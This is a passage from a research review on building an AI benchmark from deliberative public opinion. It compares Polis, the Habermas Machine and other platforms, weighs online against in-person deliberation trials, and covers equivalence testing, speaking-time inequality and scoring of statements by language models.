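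A benchmark builder can ignore the groups and use the plain vote shares, which are quick to collect. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, or roughly one every eight or nine seconds. At that speed, collecting 100 votes on each of 5,000 items would take just under 1,200 participant-hours, about a hundredth of the 125,000 in the running example. It would still require nearly 18,000 people at 28 votes each, since fewer than one in ten came back for a second session.

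The builder would have to change several default settings. Polis shows some statements more often than others, favouring those that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has supported gets 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one that everyone has rejected, so an unpopular statement may never reach the people who would have supported it. A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026. Polis also records authors as agreeing with their own statements, but Gelauff estimates from their other votes that about 18% of authors probably disagreed. Showing a fixed list of items in random order would solve both problems. The builder could also recruit a representative sample, as Anthropic did when it used Polis with about 1,000 American adults to draft principles for a language model.

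These changes would produce a good opinion poll, but critics doubt that it would be deliberation. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) object that voting on separate statements may miss the reasoning behind people's views. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues also hold that deliberation has to go beyond adding up preferences. Both groups build alternatives to Polis, so they have some stake in this criticism. *Reason against the machine?* raises a more general doubt, citing the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Cristina Lafont for the view that deliberation and mass participation inevitably conflict, because in a larger crowd each person has less chance to explain a view, ask questions and get answers. Polis avoids this limit only because its participants don't question and answer each other.

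Its developers left out reply threads so that nobody could take the conversation off topic. Many statements also contain reasons. In a Seattle conversation about a $15 minimum wage, one participant asked why the public should subsidise businesses that depend on inadequate wages, and another worried that customers facing higher prices would go out less. Someone who votes on thirty statements like these has read arguments from both sides and can answer with a new statement, though only about 16% of participants write one.

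Some evidence that this kind of exchange changes minds comes from Remesh, a similar platform where people write opinions and vote on a few of those written by others. According to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the share of participants who thought the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions rose after every session in which organisers asked about this. Support for a proposed policy also rose after people had evaluated its clauses one by one. However, these are simple before-and-after comparisons, and people may think better of consultation merely because they have just been consulted.

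The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that it is reasonable to ask whether Polis surveys a population or develops a consensus. It says that organisers usually take Polis results into a dialogue among citizens, stakeholders or decision-makers. In one such dialogue, a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan, participants discussed the five statements that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of voters changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. On two other statements, an index of consensus barely moved, from 0.44 to 0.47 and from 0.41 to 0.43. A single workshop proves little, but many people evidently had not settled their views before the discussion. Their changes would alter the verdict after deliberation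 only to the extent that they did not cancel out.

The main problem with using Polis for a benchmark is that people vote on a statement within seconds of first seeing it, before reading most of what others have to say about it, so the vote share reflects first answers. The benchmark's builder could instead present arguments for and against a proposal as statements, let people react to them, and then ask for a private answer to the proposal. People would have weighed reasons before giving that answer, though nobody would have replied to their objections. It might not match the answer they would give after a live discussion.

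### The Habermas Machine: a statement for the whole group

Researchers at Google DeepMind instead had a language model work directly with people's reasons. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through communication. In experiments published in 2024, small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph explaining their position and reasons. One language model then drafted a set of possible group statements, for example 32, each meant to express common ground.

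A second model, the reward model, used each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The software turned these predictions into rankings and held a simulated election with the Schulze method, which picks the draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if one exists. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves. They critiqued the winner, and the system used the critiques to draft revised statements and ran the election again. After ranking the revisions, participants chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

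Tessler and colleagues report that groups endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, who took several minutes to do what the machine did in seconds. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. Groups also ended up less divided than they began. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample and found that, on some topics, different groups shifted in the same direction.

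The models in that experiment are now well out of date, but the design is less dated. When the researchers removed parts of the system, the simulated election proved to contribute most to the quality of the statements. It is also where unfairness could enter most easily. If the reward model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, their simulated votes will be less accurate than everyone else's. The voting rule also determines how far a large majority can ignore a small minority. Tessler and colleagues now argue that the system is valuable more for being quick, fair and scalable than for outperforming human mediators.

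The Habermas Machine doesn't save participants time, though. One question took about fifteen minutes, as long as a discussion in the running example, so with 100 people per item, 5,000 items would still take 125,000 participant-hours. The machine would save the cost of mediators, and people would spend their time writing and reading instead of waiting for a turn to speak.

Such statements might win support by being vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the machine's developers, tests whether vaguer statements generally get broader support. Raters judge whether a proposed rule permits each of a set of cases. If a share x of raters says yes to a case, the disagreement on it is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 at an even split. The rule's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all cases.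 In two large public discussions, including the Taiwanese one about Uber, vaguer statements did not attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The raters were language models, and none of the statements came from the Habermas Machine, so it remains open whether the machine's statements win support by being vague.

Even a clear statement would make a poor answer key, because somebody has to decide what it implies for each benchmark item, and readers differ. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different interpreters of the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. A benchmark builder would do better to ask for each participant's own position after the last round, which gives a distribution like the one from a deliberative poll. But participants in this procedure respond to model-written drafts meant to find common ground,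 not directly to one another, so some of the change in their positions may come from how the model framed the issue.

### Combining the parts

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley developed Deliberation.io, an open-source platform that lets organisers assemble their own procedure from ready-made modules. In a simple example from Pei and colleagues, participants use the first page to rate their support for a policy on a five-point scale. On the second page, they see how everyone has answered and are asked to explain their own position. An organiser could add background reading, a chatbot that asks about people's reasons, or a page where they vote on each other's comments, and then repeat the first question. For each item, this would give two distributions of private answers and the shift between them, which is the form a benchmark needs.

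The cause of a shift in opinion is hard to identify. In a randomised experiment on whether the military should be used against peaceful protesters, showing people a chart of how others had answered, without their reasons, increased agreement across party lines that peaceful protest deserves protection. A chatbot can also change people's opinions without any contact with other participants. *Beyond argumentation*, a paper on two preregistered experiments with 5,000 people, reports that a chatbot that prompted users to spell out their supporting arguments moderated extreme positions on gun regulation based on mental health more than writing a reflection alone did.

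A benchmark builder would have to leave out the chart of other people's answers and assign modules at random on some items to measure each one's effect.

In a pilot study on the platform, participants who first read comments close to their own view, and then more distant ones, found the process more legitimate and felt better represented than those who read comments in random order. Random order may still be better for a benchmark because it treats both sides of an issue alike.

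Dynamic Deliberation brings consensus statements into an ongoing discussion. *Beyond Moderation* describes an experiment in which participants discussed a political issue online in several rounds. Between rounds, an AI system wrote possible consensus statements and participants voted on them. The system then proposed specific points for the next round to refine and extend the emerging agreement. Participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

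This is encouraging for public debate, but the votes would be hard to use in a benchmark. Each group's statements come from its own discussion, so ten groups that start from one item may vote on ten different sentences. The builder could not pool those votes into one distribution and would need to ask every group the same fixed question at the end. The focal points could also push groups toward agreement, as the facilitator did in the hiring exercise.

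### Whether summaries keep minority views

All systems that write for a group depend on a model's ability to represent people with minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests this ability in the most detail. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had 18 language models, since superseded, summarise them. They then asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and rate a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. They used these ratings to train a small model to score the summaries from 0 to 1.

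The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented people who said it did less well than the others, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers then used a computer to pick out opinions with unusual content and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of no more than 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

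The gaps are small, but the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models also differed by only about 0.07, so choosing a better model would not obviously solve the problem. Scores also stopped improving after about 100 opinions. The measurements are somewhat uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. "Minority" was also defined in two ways, and fewer than one in ten of the people who met either definition met both. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something fairly ordinary in an uncertain tone.

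The Habermas Machine, by contrast, ended up giving minority views too much weight. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but this changed after the round of critiques, in which dissenters could object. Nobody has that chance when a model summarises a thousand opinions in one go.

Instead of summarising, organisers can show people a selection of what participants wrote. However, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that a statement can rank highest on the measures Polis and Remesh use without representing the whole group. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically compared such selection methods with others on proportional representation, coverage and diversity, and it develops an algorithm that guarantees a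 form of proportional representation.

When a benchmark collects private answers to a fixed question, minority views stay in the final count. But those answers can still be distorted if a summary or briefing that participants read beforehand leaves out an argument.

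## Whether online, in-person and asynchronous groups reach the same opinions

Organisers can collect private answers to a fixed question after a video call, a text discussion or a weekend meeting in person. Online groups avoid the cost of travel and a venue, and automated moderation also avoids the cost of human moderators. But much of the evidence that deliberation produces considered opinions comes from in-person meetings. If people would have answered differently in person, a benchmark built from online groups partly measures the effect of the format.

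The best test is to assign people to formats at random and ask everyone the same questions. Researchers have done this in Finland, the UK and Nepal.

### Three formats in Finland

In November 2023, Finnish researchers worked with Stanford, the Finnish parliament and the public innovation fund Sitra to run a deliberative poll called the Citizens' Parliament. Participants considered four citizens' initiatives, two about drugs and two about the cost of driving. Citizens' initiatives are petitions that can go to parliament once 50,000 people have signed them.

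Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*) invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns and selected participants from the 2,333 who volunteered, using a lottery with quotas. The 671 people who took part each attended for one weekend and received €200. A second lottery had divided them among three formats: 200 met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators, 234 met on Zoom with human moderators, and 237 used the Stanford platform without a human moderator. The same moderators worked in the hotel and on Zoom. The procedure was otherwise the same in all three formats.

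The full report combines the three formats, and average opinion on all four initiatives shifted significantly. Jäske (2024), a member of the research team, gave separate averages for each format in a slide presentation. The scale runs from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree):

| Initiative | Online, automated | Online, human moderator | In person, human moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
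| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish a tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |

Opinion moved in the same direction in every format, but the in-person groups moved furthest on all four initiatives, by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 on the automated platform. On the two drug initiatives the differences were modest, and the automated groups moved slightly more than those on Zoom. On fuel prices, the automated groups hardly moved. They started 0.5 points above the in-person groups and ended 1.9 points above them. On the diesel tax, the automated groups still leaned towards abolition after deliberation while the in-person groups leaned against it, so a benchmark builder would get a different answer key from each.

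Jäske described the statistical analysis as unfinished. In a later conference abstract, *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Grönlund and Herne report slight differences in how much opinions changed but conclude that the format did not affect the outcomes overall. The table supports this conclusion for the direction of change. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with the result on fuel prices, although the differences might shrink if one averaged several questions on each topic or adjusted for the groups' initial opinions.

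A difference in learning doesn't seem to explain why the automated groups moved less. Their share of correct answers on a knowledge test rose from 31% to 51%, almost as high as the hotel groups' 54%. Attendance might explain some of the difference. According to figures in the catalogue by Gelauff and colleagues, people on the automated platform spent an average of about 3.5 of the 5.8 scheduled hours in rooms. If the hotel groups attended nearly all of their sessions, they had more time to change their minds. Jäske also notes that fuel taxation was technical and hard to discuss, so groups may have needed more help with it than they could get from a queue and a timer.

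About 83% of participants in the automated groups were very or fairly satisfied with the event, compared with 93% on Zoom and 95% in the hotel. People in the automated groups also gave lower ratings for how well others had listened to them and how often others had explained their opinions. Differences between Zoom and the Stanford platform other than the presence of a moderator may explain some of this.

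### What it takes to show that two formats agree

The British research foundation Nesta made a simpler comparison in 2025. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes how Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services, 18 in person and 18 online. The workshops lasted three and a half hours, with the same materials and core team of facilitators in both formats. Participants answered questions before and after about five attitudes, including their trust in public-sector AI and their comfort with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers rose by an average of 0.39 points, with no significant difference between formats.

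Every workshop had a human facilitator, so the trial provides no evidence about automated moderation. In-person participants also used Zeitgeist, Nesta's own digital platform, which made the two formats more alike than an ordinary meeting and video call. Nesta warns that the results may not hold on other platforms. It also found no difference in how people rated the quality of deliberation, but the average rating was 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for one format to score higher.

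Enjoyment did differ, at 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online. Nesta argues that a trial able to detect this half-point gap would probably have detected any equally large gap in the other outcomes. But a gap that is small on a ten-point scale can be large compared with an attitude shift of 0.39. If the trial was equally sensitive on both scales, relative to their range, it would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference between a shift of 0.47 points in one format and 0.32 in the other.

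A non-significant difference between two formats may mean that they lead to the same opinions, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. This ambiguity matters especially when researchers expect to find no difference. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an earlier abstract about the Finnish trial by Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues, lists equal opinion change in the three formats as one of its hypotheses. If a non-significant result counted as confirmation, a smaller and noisier trial would have been more likely to confirm that hypothesis.

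An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that the formats agree. Before seeing the data, researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the formats and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

Suppose a benchmark builder is willing to ignore differences of up to 5 percentage points in support for a proposal. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares in favour in the two formats, and n people answer in each, the interval is

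(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.645 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For a proposal that splits people roughly evenly, this could lead to any of four conclusions:

| People per format | Difference found | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 points | −11.6 to 11.6 | Too uncertain to say |
| 2,000 | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.6 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 1.8 to 4.2 | Different, but equivalent for this purpose |
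| 1,000 | 12 points | 8.3 to 15.7 | Different by more than the margin |

The first row has as many people per format as the ten rooms in the running example. With that few people, the builder could not claim that the formats agreed even if both produced the same share. If the formats really were identical, the builder would need about 1,700 people in each to have an 80% chance of showing that they agree on one proposal. The true number is higher because people in the same room influence each other.

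Suppose the Finnish trial had used an equivalence margin of half a point on the ten-point scale. Jäske's slides give no standard deviations, but if individual opinion changes had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 90% interval around each difference between the automated and in-person groups would extend about 0.5 points either way. The groups' opinion shifts differed by 0.3 points on drug-use rooms and 0.2 on cannabis, so both intervals would cross the margin and leave equivalence unproven. On the other two initiatives, fuel prices and the diesel tax, the shifts differed by 1.4 and 1.1 points, so the intervals would lie entirely outside the margin, which would be evidence against equivalence.

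Still, Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* quotes Kaisa Herne, one of the lead researchers, who called the automated format a viable way of involving people at considerably lower cost. The format may be enough for a parliament that wants to know which way opinion moves when people study an issue, but a benchmark builder also has to know where opinion ends up.

### Nepal, Japan and an American climate poll

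The trial in Nepal tested the Stanford platform under harder technical conditions. In May 2025, 268 people deliberated about agricultural policy in 40 online rooms, using audio without video, while others met in person. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there. That is encouraging for places with slow internet, but it does not establish that the groups would reach the same verdict on each question. A fault also hid the platform's nudges during the trial, so the online groups did not get the full automated format.

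An earlier comparison from Japan is much weaker evidence on opinions. *Effectiveness of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform*, by Siu and Wakao, compares transcripts of a national, in-person deliberation about energy policy in 2012 with those of an online one about solar power in Tokyo in 2020. The comparison can show whether people gave reasons or engaged with each other in both settings, but not whether they would have reached the same opinions, because the questions, participants and year were all different. The 2012 deliberation took place the year after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

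The largest of these studies had no in-person groups. In September 2021, 962 Americans deliberated in 104 small groups on the Stanford platform, in an event called America in One Room: Climate and Energy. A separate sample of 661 people from the same survey panel answered essentially the same questionnaire at the same times without deliberating. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

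The figure of 66 comes from comparing participants only with their own earlier answers, so news events or the experience of taking the survey twice could have contributed. The researchers ran a stricter test on the 27 most polarised questions, those on which at least 15% of each party held opposite extreme positions. On 22 of them, participants changed significantly more than people who were only surveyed. Some effect remained a year later, when the importance people gave to climate change was more closely tied to their preferred party in Congress among those who had deliberated.

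This is good evidence that automated discussion, together with briefings and expert panels, changes people's opinions. Its one weakness as an experiment is that the researchers drew two separate samples and weighted them to be comparable, instead of randomly dividing people who had agreed to deliberate. People willing to spend hours discussing climate policy may be more open to changing their minds than others. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Norwegian study that avoided this problem by having two groups deliberate about different topics and using each as the control for the other. A large benchmark could do the same with little extra work. Its participants would discuss different items anyway, so organisers would only have to survey each person about a few items they did not discuss.

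The American climate poll was held online, so even good controls could not show whether an in-person event would have produced the same answers. The researchers compare it with an earlier national event held in person, where opinions also became less polarised, but those participants discussed five issue areas and answered different questions. DeliberationBench includes the climate poll among its sources, so a model that scores well on those proposals agrees with people who deliberated online. Nobody has shown how well it would agree with the same people if they had deliberated in person over a weekend.

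### Live and asynchronous discussion

In all these comparisons, people talked to each other in real time. There is far less evidence on asynchronous text discussions, in which people come and go. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to live or asynchronous deliberation on the same topic and compared their final opinions.

The closest evidence comes from separate studies. Sandover, Moseley and Devine-Wright (2020), in *Rapid Review*, describe a large British experiment, published in 2013, in which opinions shifted only weakly in asynchronous forums. People who read the forum without posting were even less likely to change their minds, and the experimenters concluded that "active engagement appears to be critical". But people chose whether to post, and those who didn't may have been less interested from the start. Requiring everyone to post might not make them as open to persuasion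 as those who posted voluntarily.

The contrast between those weak shifts and the large ones in the American climate poll also doesn't show that live discussion works better, because the topics, participants, briefings and technology all differed. Online deliberation of any kind was harder at the time. Strandberg and Grönlund (2012), in *Online Deliberation and Its Outcome*, reported technical problems and fairly modest effects from a Finnish pilot on a purpose-built platform. Newer text systems, such as those that draft group statements or show people a selection of comments, have changed opinions in experiments, but researchers have not tested them against live discussion either.

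Without a direct comparison, a benchmark builder has to reason from the difficulties of each format. Gelauff and colleagues note that in live discussion, availability quickly becomes a deciding factor in who can take part. An evening session excludes many people who work shifts or care for children, and their opinions may differ from those of people who can attend. Others join but don't finish. The platform assigned 1,262 people to rooms in the American climate poll, but the published analysis covers only 962, about three quarters, because such reports count only people who completed both surveys.

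Asynchronous discussion lets people choose when to take part, but makes exchange harder. Someone who raises an objection may have left before anyone answers it, and a person who meant to reply may forget. More people drop out with each visit required. If a discussion needs four visits, and 80% of those who complete one come back for the next, only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of those who complete the first will complete all four. In the Polis conversations described earlier, where nobody had to return, fewer than one person in ten did. Those who come back probably care more about the issue than those who don't, so the final answers may overstate how strongly people feel.

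Sandover and colleagues recommend combining asynchronous and live formats. People could watch recorded presentations and read and post questions in their own time, then meet live for discussion. The Finnish organisers did part of this by posting the briefing a week in advance. A benchmark builder could move the instructions, briefing and surveys out of the live session and keep that session for discussion. Sessions would be shorter and easier to fill, but each item would still need fifteen minutes of discussion.

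A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same proposal, arguments and survey, then randomly assign half to a live discussion and half to a written one spread over three days, with the same amount of paid time. They would have to ask everyone for a final answer, including people who dropped out. Otherwise, the groups' answers could differ because people who finish a three-day written discussion are more persistent than people who join a call.

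### From average shifts to single verdicts

Even a large trial that showed equal average shifts would not show that the formats are interchangeable for a benchmark. Suppose that online discussion raises support for four proposals by 16, 0, 8 and 8 percentage points, while in-person discussion raises it by 0, 16, 8 and 8. The average shift is 8 points in both formats. But if support was the same beforehand, a model that exactly matched the results from one format would be off by 16 points on each of the first two proposals when scored against the other. Nesta's figure of 0.39 is an average of this kind, taken over five attitudes.

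Averages also give little information about how answers are spread. An average of 5 on the Finnish scale could come from a group where everyone chose 5 or from one split evenly between 0 and 10. *Beyond Polarization* makes the related point that an average shift can hide whether individuals changed places or all moved in parallel. People changing places doesn't affect the group's verdict, but a difference in spread does, so a benchmark builder has to compare the whole distribution of answers for each item.

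With 5,000 items, nobody can afford 1,700 people per format for each one. Builders could instead estimate how large the differences between formats typically are. They could take 200 items and have ten rooms of ten people discuss each one online and another ten rooms discuss it in person. At fifteen minutes per discussion, this would use 10,000 participant-hours, or 8% of the full plan. The measured differences would be partly chance, which the builders could subtract:

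variance of true differences = variance of measured differences − variance expected from sampling

With 100 people per format and evenly split opinions, sampling alone produces differences between formats with a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. If the measured differences had a standard deviation of 9 points, the true differences would have a standard deviation of √(9² − 7.1²), or about 5.5 points. With 200 items, the uncertainty range for that estimate would be roughly 4 to 7 points. The builders would also have to check how much rooms in the same format differ, or they would mistake some of that variation for an effect of the format.

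A typical difference of 5.5 points would be small compared with the 25-point gap between the best models and the Reddit commenters in the study by Russo and colleagues. If the differences went in both directions, they would hardly affect a score averaged over thousands of items. But if online groups consistently changed their opinions less than in-person groups, as they did in Finland, the differences would not cancel out, and the whole benchmark would favor models closer to people's first answers.

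However, in-person answers need not be the standard. Participants who meet at a hotel spend meals and evenings together, which may help them understand each other but may also make them more reluctant to disagree. A benchmark builder could define the verdict as what people think after fifteen minutes of automated video discussion and use that format for every item. The claim would be narrower, but it would not require showing that the formats agree. The builder could not fill gaps with results from older, in-person polls, since a model's score could then differ between two items simply because people had discussed them in different formats.

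## Who speaks in large deliberations and whose reasons prevail

Participants in a deliberative poll answer each survey question privately, and every answer has the same weight, but the discussion that shapes those answers is less equal. Some people turn down the invitation, others come but hardly speak, and some speak at length without persuading anyone. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, quotas can bring in enough pensioners, but they can't ensure that the pensioners speak or that anyone listens to them.

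Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone, in *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, ask whether people recruited in later waves of invitations speak, interrupt and vote differently from those recruited earlier. Their data come from a 2023 event on AI chatbots with 1,541 participants in four countries. If people who are hard to recruit also speak less, most of the talking could still come from people who like this kind of event, even when the participants match the census.

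### The Gini coefficient of speaking time

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality, but it works equally well for talk. It is 0 when everyone speaks the same amount and 1 when one person does all the talking. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, calculated it with a formula that reaches 1 even in small groups:

G = (N + 1)/(N − 1) − 2 × Σ(rank × amount) / (N × (N − 1) × average amount)

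N is the number of people in the room, and the person who talked most has rank 1. Suppose the ten people in one room of the running example take 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 of the twenty full turns that fit into fifteen minutes. Multiplying each number by its rank and adding up gives 65, and the average is 2 turns, so

G = 11/9 − 2 × 65/(10 × 9 × 2) = 0.50

Two people picked at random from this room differ by 2 turns on average, and G is that difference divided by twice the average number of turns.

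As *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) points out, the Gini coefficient does not measure the total amount of participation, so a deliberation where everyone says one sentence scores as well as one where everyone speaks for five minutes. It also doesn't identify who is quiet, and its value depends on the unit used to measure participation. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) calculates a similar index for both turns and words, because someone who rarely speaks may speak at length.

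### Who talks in live discussions

The formula's most useful application comes from a 2012 trial in four American cities. The American Institutes for Research randomly assigned people to different ways of discussing whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the medical evidence. A total of 961 people took part in discussions, and Showers and colleagues later counted their words:

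| Format | Average group size | Gini coefficient for words |
|---|---|---|
| One two-hour meeting in person | 13 | 0.35 |
| Two meetings in person | 12 | 0.37 |
| Panel of two and a half days in person | 24 | 0.45 |
| Four online voice sessions | 9.5 | 0.44 |
| Optional text forum between the two meetings | 12 | 0.70 |

Showers and colleagues conclude that the online voice sessions were on a par with meeting in person. That is generous, because the online groups matched only the panel, which had more than twice as many people per group, and were significantly less equal than the two formats closer to them in size. But the online groups had only light facilitation by students, while the in-person groups had active facilitators, so the medium may not be the cause. In the online voice sessions, white participants contributed somewhat more words than others and black participants somewhat fewer.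 The same gap appeared in the single two-hour meetings, despite the facilitators.

*Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of live text chat, analysed 1,609 participants in 275 sessions on the platform Common Ground for Action. Each session had a human moderator and 5 to 12 participants. Women posted 8% fewer comments than men, but their comments were longer, and the total number of words did not differ significantly. Non-white participants posted 16% fewer comments and 17% fewer words than white participants. People over 65 wrote 24% fewer words than those under 30, but middle-aged people posted the most comments.

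The researchers suspect that text chat helped women because nobody can interrupt a typed comment. They found that men and women participated more equally when the moderator had a recognisably female name, but only because men wrote less. Neither participants nor moderators were randomly assigned, and about three quarters of the sample was under 30, so these figures describe one set of sessions and may not hold for the wider public.

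Stanford's speaking queue limits the length of a turn but not the number of turns a person can take. In a room of ten people with twenty turns, the Gini coefficient of speaking time is 0 (equal time) if everyone keeps asking to speak, but rises to 0.78 if only three people ask and they share all the turns. Gelauff and colleagues report that the designers tried a queue that weighted people's places in line and found it slightly fairer, but chose the plain one because participants could see how it worked.

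Shaping Our Future, a deliberative poll that Stanford ran in May 2021, mostly with American students, used the plain queue. Participants discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a proposed Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) found that people spoke for an average of 208 seconds on the first day, with a standard deviation of 203. Of 589 participants, 61 never spoke, and one spoke for 1,069 seconds, about five times the average. Differences between rooms accounted for only about 5% of the variation, so most of the inequality was among people in the same discussion. If speaking times followed an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, the Gini coefficient would be 0.5, as in the worked example.

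Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after adjustment for race and education. White participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than others. Education had a less consistent effect. Participants with less education than the typical student in the sample were much more likely to stay silent on the first day, but those who did speak on the second day spoke 26% longer. Kim's statistical model treats every second of speech as a separate event, which makes these gaps look more certain than they are. This problem affects turn counts less, and men still took 27% and 33% more turns. Gender, race and education together explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people spoke, and every group included both talkative and quiet people.

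The platform's nudges do little to change this. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared 27,899 cases in which the software nudged someone who had been silent for three minutes with 5,222 in which it randomly skipped the nudge. Within 30 seconds, 10.4% of those who got a nudge asked to speak, compared with 6.4% of those who didn't. This is solid evidence that nudges work, but the effect is small. Twenty nudges in a fifteen-minute discussion would produce less than one extra request to speak. The first nudge had the most effect, and by the fourth, people asked to speak about as often as they did without one. The statements that followed nudges were about as good as others.

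### Text forums and the advantage of arriving early

In the 2012 trial, discussion was by far the least equal in the text forum, where people could post at any time during the week between two meetings. Many never posted. Among those who did, words were less evenly distributed than when the same people met in person, with a Gini coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.35. However, women who posted wrote about as much as men, whereas the same women spoke less than men in the meetings.

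People who posted on the forum also contributed more at the meetings than those who didn't, so the forum mainly gave talkative people another place to talk rather than drawing in quieter ones. The organisers meant it mainly for questions and personal stories, and participation might be different in a forum that required everyone to post.

On platforms built around voting, writing can be even more concentrated among a few people. In the Taiwanese consultation about Uber, only about one participant in twenty wrote a statement. Even if each of them had written the same number of statements, the Gini coefficient for writing would have been about 0.95. Votes were spread much more widely, but participants could vote only on statements that someone had already written.

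Early writers have a further advantage. In a hypothetical Polis conversation, 1,000 people visit one after another, and each casts 28 votes, the typical number for a first session, on statements chosen at random from those available. During these visits, the list grows steadily from 20 statements to 200.

| When the statement appears | Expected number of votes |
|---|---|
| At the start | 350 |
| After 500 visitors | 93 |
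| After 900 visitors | 15 |

Early statements tend to get more votes than later ones because more visitors are still to come and fewer statements are competing for votes. Sorting by popularity would widen the gap, because statements with an early lead would be read more and so get more votes. Routing algorithms can narrow it by showing newer or less-seen statements more often. Polis boosts new statements in this way, though it also favors popular ones. But if 900 of 1,000 visitors have left before a statement appears, no algorithm can get it more than 100 votes. A benchmark with a fixed list of items avoids this problem for the items, but not for arguments that participants add along the way.

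### How researchers score thousands of statements

Speaking time shows who had the chance to persuade others, but researchers have to classify what people said to find out which statements were associated with changes of mind. Shaping Our Future produced 6,232 statements long enough to analyse.

In a 2024 study, Gelauff and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, since superseded, could rate statements from 1 to 5 on whether they gave examples or anecdotes, introduced new ideas, built on what others had said, and were likely to improve the discussion that followed. Eight research assistants rated 30 of the same statements. The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of one, two or three assistants to see which were closer to the average of the remaining assistants. The model's ratings were closer than those of single assistants on all four criteria and those of pairs on three, but groups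 of three were closer than the model on all four.

Doing better than one assistant is a modest achievement, because the assistants agreed only weakly to moderately with each other. The model was also biased, rating statements 0.64 points lower than people did for examples and anecdotes and 0.31 points higher for their likely effect on the discussion. The gap on examples and anecdotes was slightly larger for men's statements than for women's, but with 15 statements from each group, this could easily be chance. A constant bias matters little when researchers compare rooms that the same model has scored. Speech-to-text software might garble a particular accent, though, and a resulting bias against those speakers would matter more.

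Scoring a 45-minute discussion cost less than $4 at 2024 prices, about a quarter of the researchers' estimate for one human rater. At that rate, scoring the 50,000 fifteen-minute discussions in the running example would cost at most about $67,000.

### Whose reasons prevail

*Beyond Polarization* links these scores to opinions. A newer model rated each statement in Shaping Our Future as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). People find this difficult too. Four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements and all agreed on only 15. In 94% of comparisons with an individual student, the model was at least as close to the students' consensus as that student was, though most of these were ties.

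The researchers then averaged the ratings for each proposal in each room. With three proposals in 60 rooms and five in 56, they had 460 averages to compare with the change in the room's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. After adjusting for the room's initial opinion, the number of statements and the proposal itself, they found roughly

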